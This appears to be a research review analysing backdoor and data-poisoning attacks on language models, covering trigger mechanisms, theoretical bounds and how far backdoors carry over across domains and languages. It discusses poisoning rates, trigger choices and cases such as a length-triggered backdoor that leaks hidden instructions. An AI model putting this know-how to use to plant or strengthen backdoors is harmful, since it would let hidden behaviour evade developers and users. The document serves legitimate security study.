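If the explanation holds more generally, a typical attack on a film-review classifier should give the string "cf" a large weight, because most of the training reviews are clean and lack it. This contrast between poisoned and clean reviews covers only the kinds of text in the clean data, so it gives the model no evidence about what "cf" means in, for example, a legal contract. For a meaning-based trigger, the contrast comes from clean texts on neighbouring subjects, which should make the backdoor behaviour fall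 off more steeply as inputs become less similar to the poisoned data.

### What a trigger does inside the model

Some research on models' internal workings supports the idea that a literal trigger gets its own strong signal. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of French-English models whose developers planted harmless backdoors. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German. The researchers ran a model on a fake trigger, replaced part of its internal activity with that from a real trigger, and measured how much more likely the switch became. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

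The later stages are less specific to the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues ranked the model's attention heads, components that move information between words, by their effect on the switch, then made a second ranking for ordinary text in the target language. The top ten heads in the two rankings had between three and six in common, far more than chance would produce. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) likewise divides the process into detecting the trigger, carrying a signal through the middle layers, and redirecting the output.

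If the last stage uses components that also respond to ordinary text, the surrounding text could strengthen or weaken the effect of a trigger even after the model has fully recognised it. Lasnier and colleagues did not test this. They took all their passages from one collection of educational web pages and averaged the results across passages.

A trigger can also change which inputs a model represents as similar. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, backdoored CLIP, a model that produces embeddings of images and captions, by poisoning 0.01% of its training data. Any two images with the trigger patch then had a similarity of about 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for natural images. An independent encoder would presumably still give patched images of a dog and a lorry very different embeddings, so its distances could be large for inputs that the backdoored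 model represents as nearly the same. Language models can show a similar shift. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), adding a trigger to a harmful request moved the model's internal representation of it away from that of the original request and towards those of harmless ones.

A feature that tracks the trigger almost perfectly may not cause the backdoor behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that individual internal features of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model often distinguished real triggers from control inputs with near-perfect accuracy, but that this accuracy was a poor guide to which features caused the language switch. Embedding distance could likewise closely track how often a backdoor succeeds without measuring anything the model uses.

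### When a nearby input must also succeed

There is a general argument for expecting success near a known success, and it doesn't depend on the details of the toy model. Let $g(x)$ be the victim model's score for a triggered input $x$, with the planted behaviour appearing above zero. Suppose that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between triggered inputs:

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\,d(x, x')$$

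If $x$ succeeds with a score of $m$, called its margin, then

$$g(x') \ge m - L\,d(x, x')$$

and the right-hand side is positive whenever $d(x,x') < m/L$. Every triggered input within that distance of $x$ must also succeed.

In the toy model, the meaning-based backdoor's score changes by 3 per unit of similarity. An input at similarity 0.9 has a margin of 0.7, so the backdoor is guaranteed to work until similarity falls by 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23, to about 0.67. The literal trigger has a margin of 1.45 at the same point, and its score changes by only 0.5 per unit, so it is guaranteed to work for a drop of up to 2.9, which is more than the whole similarity scale.

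The condition is sufficient for success but not necessary, so an input outside the guaranteed region may succeed or fail. $L$ describes the steepest change anywhere, and the score may fall much more slowly on the way to a particular input, or even rise. With a margin of 1 and $L = 5$, the guarantee ends at a distance of 0.2, but if the score falls by only 1 per unit in some direction, the behaviour continues to a distance of 1. The same inequality implies that if a triggered input fails with a score of $-m$, all other triggered inputs within a distance of $m/L$ also fail.

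For a language model, $L$ is rarely known. It is the steepest change over every possible pair of texts, so a sample of pairs gives only a lower bound. Researchers can calculate an upper bound for each layer and multiply these together, but over many layers the product usually becomes too large to be useful.

The choice of encoder can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose that inserting "cf" moves a review's embedding by 0.01 but raises the victim's score by 3. If the comparison included texts without the trigger, $L$ would have to be at least 300, and a margin of 1.45 would guarantee success only within a distance of about 0.005. Comparing only triggered inputs removes that jump, but the victim's score may change just as sharply with other details that barely move the embedding. Feng and colleagues use a similar margin condition for image triggers and don't estimate a global $L$ either.

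### How far one poisoned example reaches

The margin argument leaves open how quickly the score actually falls, and this varies between kinds of model. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, analysed it for kernel regression, which makes predictions using a function, the kernel, that measures how similar two inputs are. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression with a specific kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, under certain training conditions. Adding one poisoned example $x_p$ with label $y_p$ changes the prediction for a triggered input $x_a$ by

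$$\frac{\langle \phi(x_p), \phi(x_a)\rangle_{\perp}}{\langle \phi(x_p), \phi(x_p)\rangle_{\perp}}\,\bigl(y_p - f(x_p)\bigr)$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the features of $x$, and the symbol ⊥ means that only the part of the features that the clean data do not already account for enters the product. The last factor is the difference between the planted label and the clean model's prediction for the poisoned example. The fraction measures how much of the poisoned example's new content the later input shares. It is 0 if they have none of it in common and 1 if they have the same content, so for this class of models the formula is an exact version of the shared-features account.

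Hayase and Oh then compared two kernels on an artificial dataset. They arranged the clean points in two long rows, one for each label, with positions from −100 to 100, and placed one poisoned point at position 0. With the Laplace kernel, which gives nearby points much more weight than distant ones, the trigger changed the prediction for only one test point, and the poisoned point had almost no influence beyond a distance of 10. With the neural tangent kernel, the trigger changed the prediction for every test point in the row.

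For some models, a backdoor works only if the poisoned data is close to the deployment inputs, while for others closeness hardly matters, even with the same clean data. Hayase and Oh conjecture that real neural networks are like the second kind, in which training examples affect predictions even on distant inputs.

Other theorems give closeness a larger role, partly because of their assumptions. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) proves that a model's confidence in the target label rises as triggered test images become more similar to the poisoned training images. The proof treats the network as a kernel regression and the images as samples from a uniform distribution. *SCALE-UP* (2023) assumes a kernel that shrinks rapidly with distance, so nearby poisoned examples count for more by construction.

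### Poisoning rate, trigger and clean data

The statistical theory in Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, makes weaker assumptions about the learning algorithm. An input is a list of numbers, possibly an embedding, with a label of 0 or 1. The attacker selects each training example with probability $\rho$, the poisoning rate, adds a fixed vector $\eta$ to it as the trigger, and changes its label to 0. The main result limits the model's average loss on triggered inputs, $r^{\mathrm{bd}}$:

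$$r^{\mathrm{bd}} \le \frac{r^{\mathrm{poi}}}{\rho} + \frac{C}{\rho^{\alpha}}\left[\max_{i=0,1} h_i\!\left(\frac{\lVert\eta\rVert}{4}\right)\right]^{\alpha}$$

Here $r^{\mathrm{poi}}$ is the average loss on new data with the same mixture of clean and poisoned examples, and $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the loss function. The quantity $h_i(r)$ is the share of clean inputs with label $i$ that lie at least $r$ from their class average along the trigger's direction.

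The first term depends on the poisoning rate $\rho$. If the average loss on the mixture is 0.01 and 5% of the examples are poisoned, the poisoned examples could account for all of that loss, and their average loss would then be 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The matching bound for clean inputs has $1-\rho$ in place of $\rho$, so a higher poisoning rate tightens the bound for triggered inputs and loosens it for clean ones.

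The second term depends on how easily the model could confuse triggered inputs with clean ones, so a trigger of a given length has a much stronger guarantee in a direction where clean data vary less. For example, suppose the loss is the absolute error, for which $C$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, the poisoning rate is 5%, and the trigger has length 8 and is at right angles to the line between the class averages. If the clean data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in the trigger's direction, about 4.6% of them lie at least 2 from the average. The term is then 0.91, which makes the guarantee almost useless because the loss can't exceed 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the share is about 0.006% and the term falls to roughly 0.001.

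A rare string such as "cf" plausibly corresponds to a direction in which clean text hardly varies. The toy model also gives a distinctive literal trigger a large weight, but for a different reason. The theory fits meaning-based triggers poorly, because adding a topic does not shift every text in the same way.

The bound requires clean data to become less dense away from each class average, and the loss to change smoothly with the prediction. If the trigger points along the line between the class averages, it must also be large enough. Wang and colleagues found the expected effect of trigger size in an image experiment, where raising the brightness of a trigger patch from 15 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, increased accuracy on triggered images from 0.87 to 0.99.

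They leave open what happens when the poisoning rate $\rho$ approaches zero. Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents suffices even in much larger datasets, so the rate an attack needs falls as the dataset grows. As $\rho$ shrinks, the bound can become too loose to be informative while the attack continues to work. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) addresses the extreme case of a single poisoned example, but for much simpler models.

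Newer theory also qualifies the claim that larger triggers work better. Wang and colleagues assume that the trigger is the same in training and at deployment. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) kept the deployment trigger fixed and varied the strength of the training trigger. Attack success rose to a peak and then declined, because very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to classify that they barely affect what the model learns. Flynn and colleagues agree that triggers are most effective along directions in which the clean data varies little. Their proofs cover linear models and normally distributed data, and an image network showed the same patterns.

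The distance in Wang and colleagues' theory is between triggered and clean inputs. The theory assumes that triggered test inputs have the same distribution as the poisoned training examples, so it does not cover a distribution shift. A standard argument extends it a little. If no kind of triggered input is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the poisoned distribution, the average loss in use is at most $k$ times $r^{\mathrm{bd}}$. But no finite $k$ exists if the model receives triggered inputs that the poisoned distribution could never produce, such as Japanese reviews when all the training reviews were in English.

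## What happens when poisoned text and test text come from different domains?

Much of the evidence on changes of domain comes from experiments on a related question, whether a backdoor survives when the victim trains the model further on clean data. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) reports an early experiment with BERT, in which rare trigger strings often, but not always, kept working when the poisoned text came from another domain. The later clean training makes it hard to tell how much of each drop in the attack's success was due to the change of domain.

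### Poisoning one corpus and testing on another

In this scenario, the attacker trains BERT on poisoned data and publishes it for others to build on. The victim downloads the model and trains it further (fine-tunes it) on clean examples of the victim's task. Kurita and colleagues compared two assumptions about what the attacker knows. With "full data knowledge", the attacker has the victim's dataset and poisons a copy of it. Under "domain shift", the attacker has only a dataset for a similar task from a different domain. In both cases, the victim's fine-tuning data and the test texts come from the same corpus.

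The triggers were five rare strings, including "cf", and the target labels were positive, non-toxic and non-spam. ASR is calculated only on test texts whose true label differs from the target. The table shows results for plain poisoning, which takes no special measures against later fine-tuning. In the harsher setting, the victim used a learning rate 2.5 times as high and updated the model after every 8 examples instead of every 32. The clean score is accuracy for sentiment and, for toxicity, macro F1, which weights both labels equally.

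| Test corpus | Poisoned corpus | ASR, standard fine-tuning | Clean score | ASR, harsher fine-tuning | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | None | 4.2% | 92.9 | 6.3% | 90.9 |
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 100% | 91.5 | 39.5% | 89.5 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 100% | 90.8 | 25.5% | 87.0 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 100% | 91.4 | 14.7% | 82.3 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 14.5% | 83.1 | 10.3% | 76.6 |
| OffensEval (toxicity) | None | 7.3% | 80.2 | 13.9% | 79.3 |
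| OffensEval | OffensEval | 99.2% | 78.3 | 56.7% | 78.3 |
| OffensEval | Jigsaw | 74.2% | 81.2 | 57.1% | 79.9 |
| OffensEval | Twitter | 79.5% | 77.3 | 49.6% | 79.6 |

With standard fine-tuning, poisoned Yelp or Amazon reviews worked as well as poisoned SST-2 sentences, which fits the prediction that distance between domains matters little for a distinctive literal trigger. But poisoned IMDb reviews hardly worked at all, and in the toxicity task, using the two outside corpora lowered the attack's success rate by about 20 and 25 percentage points. Variants of the attack designed to survive fine-tuning reduced these differences considerably.

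The third task was spam detection on the Enron email collection, where the ASR is misleading and provides almost no evidence about the effect of domain. Plain poisoning reached an ASR of 97.1% with matched data and 97.3% with Lingspam, another email corpus, but the clean macro F1 score fell from 99 to 41 in both cases. A model that called every email legitimate would score about 41 if roughly 70% of the emails were legitimate, and it would misclassify every triggered spam message even if the trigger had no effect.

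### Two effects in one number

In this design, a backdoor planted with outside text can fail because the test texts differ from the poisoned ones or because clean fine-tuning weakens it. Fine-tuning also weakens the backdoor when the domains match, so comparing attacks with mismatched and matched domains partly separates the two effects. It separates them fully only if fine-tuning weakens both backdoors equally.

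To see why, let $A_n(P)$ be the ASR on a test corpus $T$ after poisoning with corpus $P$ and then $n$ steps of clean fine-tuning on $T$. The loss from fine-tuning is $E_n(P) = A_0(P) - A_n(P)$. The gap between the matched and shifted attacks is then

$$A_n(T) - A_n(P) = \bigl[A_0(T) - A_0(P)\bigr] + \bigl[E_n(P) - E_n(T)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of domain before any fine-tuning. The second is how much more fine-tuning erodes the backdoor when the domains differ. Kurita and colleagues report the ASR only after fine-tuning in their main results, so readers can calculate the sum of the two brackets but not either one separately. The 25-point gap for Jigsaw could mean that the trigger never worked well on OffensEval texts, or that it worked perfectly on them until the victim's fine-tuning damaged it.

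The harsher setting gives a little evidence about the second bracket, because the first doesn't depend on how the victim fine-tunes. Any change in the gap from the milder setting to the harsher one must therefore come from the second. For SST-2, the gap grew from 0 to 14 points with Yelp and from 0 to 25 with Amazon, so fine-tuning damaged those backdoors more than the matched one. In the toxicity task, the Jigsaw gap instead shrank from 25 points to roughly zero, because the matched backdoor lost 42 points and the Jigsaw one lost only 17.

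So erosion depends on the poisoned corpus, but not in a consistent direction. This may be partly because the ASR cannot exceed 100%. Two backdoors can both flip every label even if one has a much larger margin, and the difference affects the ASR only after fine-tuning has reduced both margins.

Further training on clean data can also erase a backdoor completely without a deliberate change of domain. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) describes a language model that reviews scientific papers and has a backdoor triggered by whole sentences. Three more passes of training on entirely new clean data cut its ASR from as much as 56% to 0% at every poisoning rate tested. If the experiment had also changed the domain, the 0% ASR would have looked like a failure to transfer.

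### A crossed experiment

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, used a more informative design. They took two corpora for each task, poisoned each of them in turn, and fine-tuned on each in turn, which gives four combinations. They put one trigger in each text. These are their ASRs for plain poisoning:

| Fine-tuned and tested on | No poisoning | Poisoned the same corpus | Poisoned the other corpus |
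|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| IMDb | 8.6% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Lingspam | 0.7% | 82.1% | 44.2% |
| Enron | 0.4% | 33.6% | 2.0% |

The sentiment rows are weak evidence about the effect of domains, because the fine-tuning was heavy enough to remove almost all of the backdoors' effect. The matched backdoor scored 12.0% and the shifted one 14.4%, compared with 8.9% for a clean model. The fine-tuning used a learning rate five times the standard rate of Kurita and colleagues. Li, Song and colleagues found that backdoors on SST-2 still worked at that standard rate, but that the ASR of plain poisoning dropped below 50% at about three and a half times the rate.

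The spam rows are the best evidence here that domain matters for a literal trigger in text. Switching to the other corpus weakened the backdoor by 38 points on Lingspam and 32 on Enron. Clean F1 scores stayed above 98, so the models were not giving every input the same answer. The fine-tuning data and settings were also the same within each row. The shifted backdoor could still have been more fragile, as the second bracket allows, but the combined loss is large enough that both domain and fragility could have contributed substantially.

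Spam classifiers may be unusually hard to backdoor. Both Kurita et al. and Li, Song et al. suggest that spam contains such strong evidence for the correct label, including repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes, that a trigger struggles to outweigh it. If so, a backdoor only narrowly succeeds even when the domains match, and a moderate change in the surrounding text could stop it. A sentence from a film review usually contains weaker evidence for its label.

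### Why did poisoned IMDb reviews fail?

Yelp and Amazon reviews each gave an ASR of 100% as substitutes for SST-2, while IMDb gave 14.5%, even though it is the closest to SST-2 in subject. IMDb and SST-2 both contain film reviews, whereas Yelp covers local businesses and the Amazon corpus covers products. Kurita and colleagues did not test why IMDb did worse, so any explanation is conjecture.

Text length may be one reason a backdoor is harder to trigger in a different domain. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) used poisoned SST-2 data to plant triggers in models, with an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, and counted how many copies of the trigger it had to insert to change a label on each corpus. The average rose with text length, from 1.00 on SST-2 to 2.35 on Amazon, 3.27 on Yelp and 4.03 on IMDb. Compared with the average SST-2 text, the average review is about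 4 times as long on Amazon, 7 times on Yelp and 13 times on IMDb, according to the paper.

Li, Song and colleagues found a similar pattern. With plain poisoning, the attack success rate on IMDb was 11.0% with one trigger in each review, 26.7% with five and 37.0% with ten. A single trigger evidently has less influence in a 230-word review than in a ten-word text.

However, these experiments concern long *test* texts. In the attack that failed, the poisoned texts were long and the test texts were short, which should have made each trigger more prominent. Long poisoned reviews might have made the trigger harder to learn, but that wouldn't explain why Yelp reviews, which are also long, caused no trouble. Length also doesn't explain some of the other counts in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*. Two corpora of abusive posts have almost the same average length, but the attack needed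 1.95 insertions on one and 6.27 on the other.

A more likely explanation is that the poisoning damaged the model's performance on clean and triggered inputs alike. After fine-tuning, the IMDb-poisoned model had a clean accuracy of only 83.1%, about eight points below the Yelp and Amazon models. Its overall error rate on clean text was therefore 16.9%, higher than its 14.5% ASR, so ordinary mistakes could account for all of its apparent attack successes.

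Two other results support this. The variants built to survive fine-tuning worked almost perfectly with IMDb text and had normal clean accuracy, so the reviews themselves did not prevent transfer to SST-2. When Li, Song and colleagues used plain poisoning on IMDb and fine-tuned on SST-2, clean accuracy was 90.4%, the same as with matched data. The collapse looks specific to one training run or one set of choices. Repeating that run with different random seeds would be an easy check, and measuring the ASR before fine-tuning would show whether the backdoor had ever worked on SST-2.

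Until someone does this, the 14.5% is weak evidence that domain shift stops backdoors. It is better evidence that the effect of domain shift is hard to forecast, since neither the subject nor the length of the reviews would have predicted the pattern across the three corpora.

### Poisoned images from another dataset

An experiment can avoid the problem of later clean training by mixing the poisoned examples into the victim's own training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, but only with images. They considered a developer who gathers data from several sources, one of which the attacker controls. That source may not resemble the others.

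The clean training data and test images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The poisoned images, 500 or 1,000 depending on the trigger, came from CIFAR-10, the larger ImageNet collection, or a mixture of the two. Li, Sun and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images fixed for each trigger and varied the share that came from CIFAR-10. ASR fell as that share decreased, for all three triggers over five repetitions. There was no later training, so erosion of the backdoor can't explain the lower ASR.

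The type of trigger made a big difference. When the poisoned images came from the test domain, a patch of two by two pixels worked about as well as a second photograph blended faintly over the whole image. Under the restrictions, the blended trigger lost much more of its effectiveness than the patch did.

The paper gives exact figures for a related restriction, in which all the poisoned images had to come from a single class. On a dataset of aerial photographs, the attack success rate fell from 91.6% to 69.2% for the patch and from 79.8% to 32.9% for the blended picture.

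Li, Sun and colleagues call the cause "entanglement", meaning that the network bases its decision on the trigger and the ordinary content together, so it loses part of its evidence when the content changes. A blended photograph resembles ordinary content more than a patch does, so it would be harder to separate from that content. In the toy model, the blended trigger would have less weight of its own, and similarity to the poison set would have more.

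The drop may also have another cause. The description of the experiment suggests that the poisoned images were the only ImageNet pictures in the training set. If so, looking like an ImageNet picture predicted the target label as reliably as the trigger did, and nothing in the training data favored the trigger. Adding clean ImageNet pictures with correct labels would remove that shortcut, much as the extra clean digits did for Clarke and colleagues. An attacker's website or dataset would probably contain such pictures too, so the experiment could overstate the drop in the situation it is meant to represent.

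Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the poison set is a crucial factor, as well as the distance between domains. On CIFAR-10, poisoned images drawn entirely from ImageNet produced a higher ASR than the same number drawn from one CIFAR-10 class, even though the CIFAR-10 images came from the test domain. The network apparently learned more about the trigger from the varied ImageNet images than from the more uniform CIFAR-10 ones.

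### Newer language models

The text experiments above used BERT, a small model by current standards, to assign labels. Recent work covers chat models that write free text. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) use a backdoor that is triggered when the input exceeds a certain number of tokens. They report an ASR of 99.49% on news articles, 99.56% on a test of logical inference and 99.92% on exam questions, and present this comparison as evidence of "transferability" across datasets.

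These figures don't measure what happens when the domain changes after poisoning. The paper's appendix describes a separate training set for each dataset, with 300 poisoned examples for each of the first two and 500 for the third. Wen and colleagues therefore retrained the model for each dataset and tested it on the same kind of text.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues used CodeAlpaca, a set of programming requests, to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal its hidden instructions when the input was long enough. The model did so in every test a few tokens above the length threshold. The researchers then fine-tuned it to sort clean news articles from AG News by topic, after which the attack success rate was about 40%. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so an ordinary performance check would not have exposed the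 backdoor.

The fall to 40% again followed both a change of data and clean training, and the task changed as well. Clean text almost never contains a string like "cf", so fine-tuning seldom directly teaches the model to ignore it. But this backdoor's trigger is text length, and some AG News articles are longer than the threshold, so the fine-tuning probably included inputs that met the trigger condition and had correct answers. That would weaken this backdoor faster than one with a rare string, even if the domain had no effect.

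*BeDKD* (2025), a backdoor defence, offers indirect evidence on how closely a literal backdoor is tied to its original domain. It removes backdoors from a classifier using clean texts and a procedure more elaborate than plain fine-tuning. For classifiers poisoned on OLID, a dataset of offensive posts, it reduced the average ASR to 1.02% with clean text from a different hate-speech corpus and to 1.54% with AI-written text. If the trigger had worked only in OLID-like text, clean examples from elsewhere would presumably have left more of the backdoor in place. But both sources were chosen to suit the same task, so the test covers a fairly small domain shift.

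*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) comes closest to testing a change of domain in isolation. It fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system message, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation. It then tests the model on general questions unrelated to finance, with no clean fine-tuning in between. It repeats the questions under six system messages, several of them without the trigger, so it can measure both attack success and false activation on the new subjects.

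The paper concludes that ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough to turn an arbitrary trigger into an effective backdoor. Adding a penalty during training confined the misbehaviour to inputs with the trigger without making it weaker. This fits the earlier account of shared features, because if every training conversation contains the trigger, the model has no examples of how to behave without it. What counts as the planted behaviour also changes with the subject. Questions that aren't about money can't be answered with bad financial advice, so the evaluation counts harmful or otherwise misaligned answers of any kind. A high rate of such answers would show that a broad tendency had spread beyond finance, which is different from attaching the same wrong label to a new kind of review.

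## Does a backdoor carry over to other languages and tasks?

Experiments on whether backdoors carry over between languages have produced results that seem to contradict each other. In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned training data in one or two languages and found that the backdoor also worked in many others. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% in all 24 cross-language tests. The experiments differ so much in design that both results could be correct.

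Let $A(p,q)$ be the ASR on inputs of kind $q$ when all the poisoned examples were of kind $p$. If $p$ is French and $q$ is German, $A(p,q)$ measures how well a backdoor planted in French works in German. We compare it with $A(p,p)$, the ASR in French itself, because a backdoor that hardly works in French has almost no effect to carry over to German.

### Poisoning one or two languages

He and colleagues used six European and six Asian languages. For each language, they had 5,000 pairs of requests and answers for training and 300 for testing. Their main victim model was the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. The trigger was the sentence "I like this topic." at the end of a request, translated into the request's language. The planted behaviour was a fixed insult, a refusal in English, a refusal in the language of the request, or a mention of the defunct airline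 Pan American Airways.

They first poisoned 20% of the pairs in a single language, or 1.7% of all training data. The insult appeared in responses to more than 99% of triggered requests in the poisoned language, but it spread unevenly to other languages. For example, poisoning Chinese raised the attack success rate above 50% in English and Vietnamese.

Poisoning 20% of the pairs in two languages worked better. These are the ASRs after poisoning Spanish and Indonesian:

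| Test language | Insult | Refusal in English | Refusal in test language | Airline name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (poisoned) | 100% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Indonesian (poisoned) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| English | 95.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% | 99.8% |
| French | 98.7% | 99.2% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Portuguese | 96.3% | 99.8% | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| Vietnamese | 99.8% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 99.2% |
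| Chinese | 92.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Russian | 46.8% | 82.3% | 32.0% | 2.0% |
| German | 0.0% | 60.2% | 21.5% | 1.7% |
| Japanese | 8.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Korean | 2.0% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Thai | 0.5% | 14.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |

For three of the four behaviours, seven of the twelve languages exceed 90%, including the two poisoned ones. The airline name spread almost completely to five new languages and hardly at all to the other five. He and colleagues point out that BLOOM's original training data did not include German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Thai. This can't fully explain the gap, because triggered requests in Russian and German often produced a refusal in English. Perhaps the model recognised the trigger in these languages but had trouble producing the planted answer in them.

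A lower poisoning rate weakened the attack but did not stop it. When 5% of the Spanish and Indonesian pairs were poisoned (0.8% of all the data), the average attack success rate over the twelve languages was still above 65% for refusals in English and above 40% for the insult.

He and colleagues also attacked OpenAI's commercial models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They trained each model further on data in only one language, again with 20% of it poisoned, and tested for refusals in the language of the request. Poisoning French or Chinese data gave an average ASR of about 99% across all twelve languages on GPT-4o.

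The two models differed most when the poisoned language was Thai. The average ASR in the other languages was 3.7% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 95.0% for GPT-4o. An independent encoder would give the same distance between a Thai request and its French translation for both models, so embedding distance alone could not have predicted the difference. A forecast would also need to account for how well the victim model handles each language.

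The paper's figure of 99% across 26 languages comes from a test that changed only the language of GPT-4o's answer. The request and the trigger stayed in the poisoned language, French or Chinese. The result shows that the planted refusal can appear in many languages, but not that triggers in 26 languages set it off.

### Translating the trigger

Most of these tests changed the language of the trigger and the surrounding text together. He and colleagues also tested BLOOM with the trigger kept in English, whatever the language of the request. With the English trigger, the average attack success rate over the twelve languages exceeded 95% for the insult, the English refusal and the airline name, about 35 percentage points more than with translated triggers.

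When the trigger string stayed the same, changing the language around it made little difference. This is good evidence for the prediction that the surrounding text matters little when the trigger is a distinctive literal string. But an English sentence at the end of a Spanish or Indonesian request is unusually distinctive, and a trigger that blended in better might have depended more on the surrounding text. Translating the trigger changes the string, so the backdoor can carry over only if the model represents the two versions similarly.

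When the fixed English trigger was meant to produce a refusal in the language of the request, only about 10% of the test answers were in that language. Most were refusals in Spanish or Indonesian, the languages of the poisoned answers. These refusals count as transfer only if the experimenter's definition of success includes refusing in the wrong language.

To look for an explanation, He and colleagues plotted BLOOM's internal representation at the last token of each triggered request in two dimensions. New-language requests that set off the backdoor lay closer to the poisoned-language requests than new-language requests that didn't. This fits the idea that closeness helps, but the last token comes immediately before the answer, so its representation probably already reflects whether the model is about to refuse or insult. The closeness could therefore be a result of the backdoor working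 rather than a cause.

### The experiment with no transfer

Li and colleagues trained three models with roughly 1, 3 and 4 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B). The training data had 2,000 pairs each in English, Chinese and French. They poisoned 200 pairs in either English or Chinese by adding the phrase "at McDonald's", or its Chinese equivalent, to the answers. In one version they inserted the phrase at a random position, and in the other a language model rewrote the answer to include it naturally.

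The 24 cross-language tests covered two poisoned languages, two ways of adding the phrase, three models and two unpoisoned test languages, with 300 requests per test. The phrase did not count as present in any test. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' multilingual abilities were too weak for the backdoor to spread.

The attack also barely worked in English when English was the poisoned language. On Llama-3.2-3B, the ASR was 0.7% with random insertion (two of 300 answers) and 1.0% with rewriting (three of 300). If the backdoor had carried over perfectly to French, with a true rate of 1%, a test of 300 requests would still have found no cases about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. At a true rate of two in 300, the chance is about 13%. The zeros for this model after English poisoning are therefore weak evidence about transfer. Chinese poisoning produced a stronger backdoor,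 so the zeros that followed it are more informative.

The attack was probably weak because the requests contained no trigger, since the description of the experiment mentions changes only to the answers. If so, poisoned and clean English requests looked alike, and the phrase appeared in one English answer in ten. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would use the phrase about 10% of the time if it sampled its answers, and perhaps almost never if it always chose the most probable next word.

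Other experiments in the same paper support this explanation, because they indicate that the three models can learn a backdoor when the poisoned data contains a trigger. An attack without a trigger poisoned 10% of a larger English dataset, but put a brand name into only 4.0% to 7.4% of the models' answers. When the trigger was the topic of Python programming, poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a planted line of code to appear in 64.5% to 71.5% of relevant answers.

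### Could both results be right?

The two papers' designs differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | He and colleagues, BLOOM | He and colleagues, OpenAI models | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Translated sentence in the request | Translated sentence in the request | None described |
| Planted behaviour | Insult, refusal or airline name | Refusal or airline name | Restaurant phrase, different in English and Chinese |
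| Poisoned pairs | 1,000 in each of one or two languages | 1,000 in one language | 200 in one language |
| Clean data in other languages | 5,000 pairs per language | None | 2,000 pairs per language |
| Model size (parameters) | 7.1 billion in the main tests | Undisclosed | About 1 to 4 billion |
| Training | Three passes, learning rate 0.00002 | Three passes through OpenAI's service | Three passes over all parameters, learning rate 0.00002 |

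The missing trigger seems the most plausible explanation, partly because a trigger changes what the model learns from the clean data. In He and colleagues' BLOOM experiments, the clean pairs in other languages did not contain the trigger, so the model could not learn from them how to respond to the trigger in those languages. Without a trigger, only the language of the request would distinguish the poisoned pairs from the rest, so clean French and Chinese answers would directly teach the model that the English phrase does not belong in those languages.

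The planted behaviour may also have affected the results. He and colleagues used one airline name in every language, whereas the restaurant phrase had an English and a Chinese form. A model could have learned to mention the restaurant but written its name in a form the test did not count. This would be hard to rule out without reading the model's answers.

Model size probably contributed too, but it is unlikely to explain a drop to zero by itself. He and colleagues report that, for refusals in the language of the request, the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM had almost twice the average attack success rate of the 560-million-parameter version. The larger model averaged 57.4%, so the smaller one must have averaged at least about 29%. Even if the smaller model scored 100% in both poisoned languages, it must have averaged at least about 14% in the other ten. The backdoor therefore showed some transfer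 in a model smaller than any that Li and colleagues tested.

The model family could matter more. Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English, reached an average ASR of 95% in three of He and colleagues' four attacks. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, averaged less than 12% for the insult and the English refusal, even with the poisoned languages included. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which left out the hateful or refusing answers that Llama 3 tended to give in the language of the request. Its score rose considerably when the researchers counted those answers, but it was still lower than the other models' scores.

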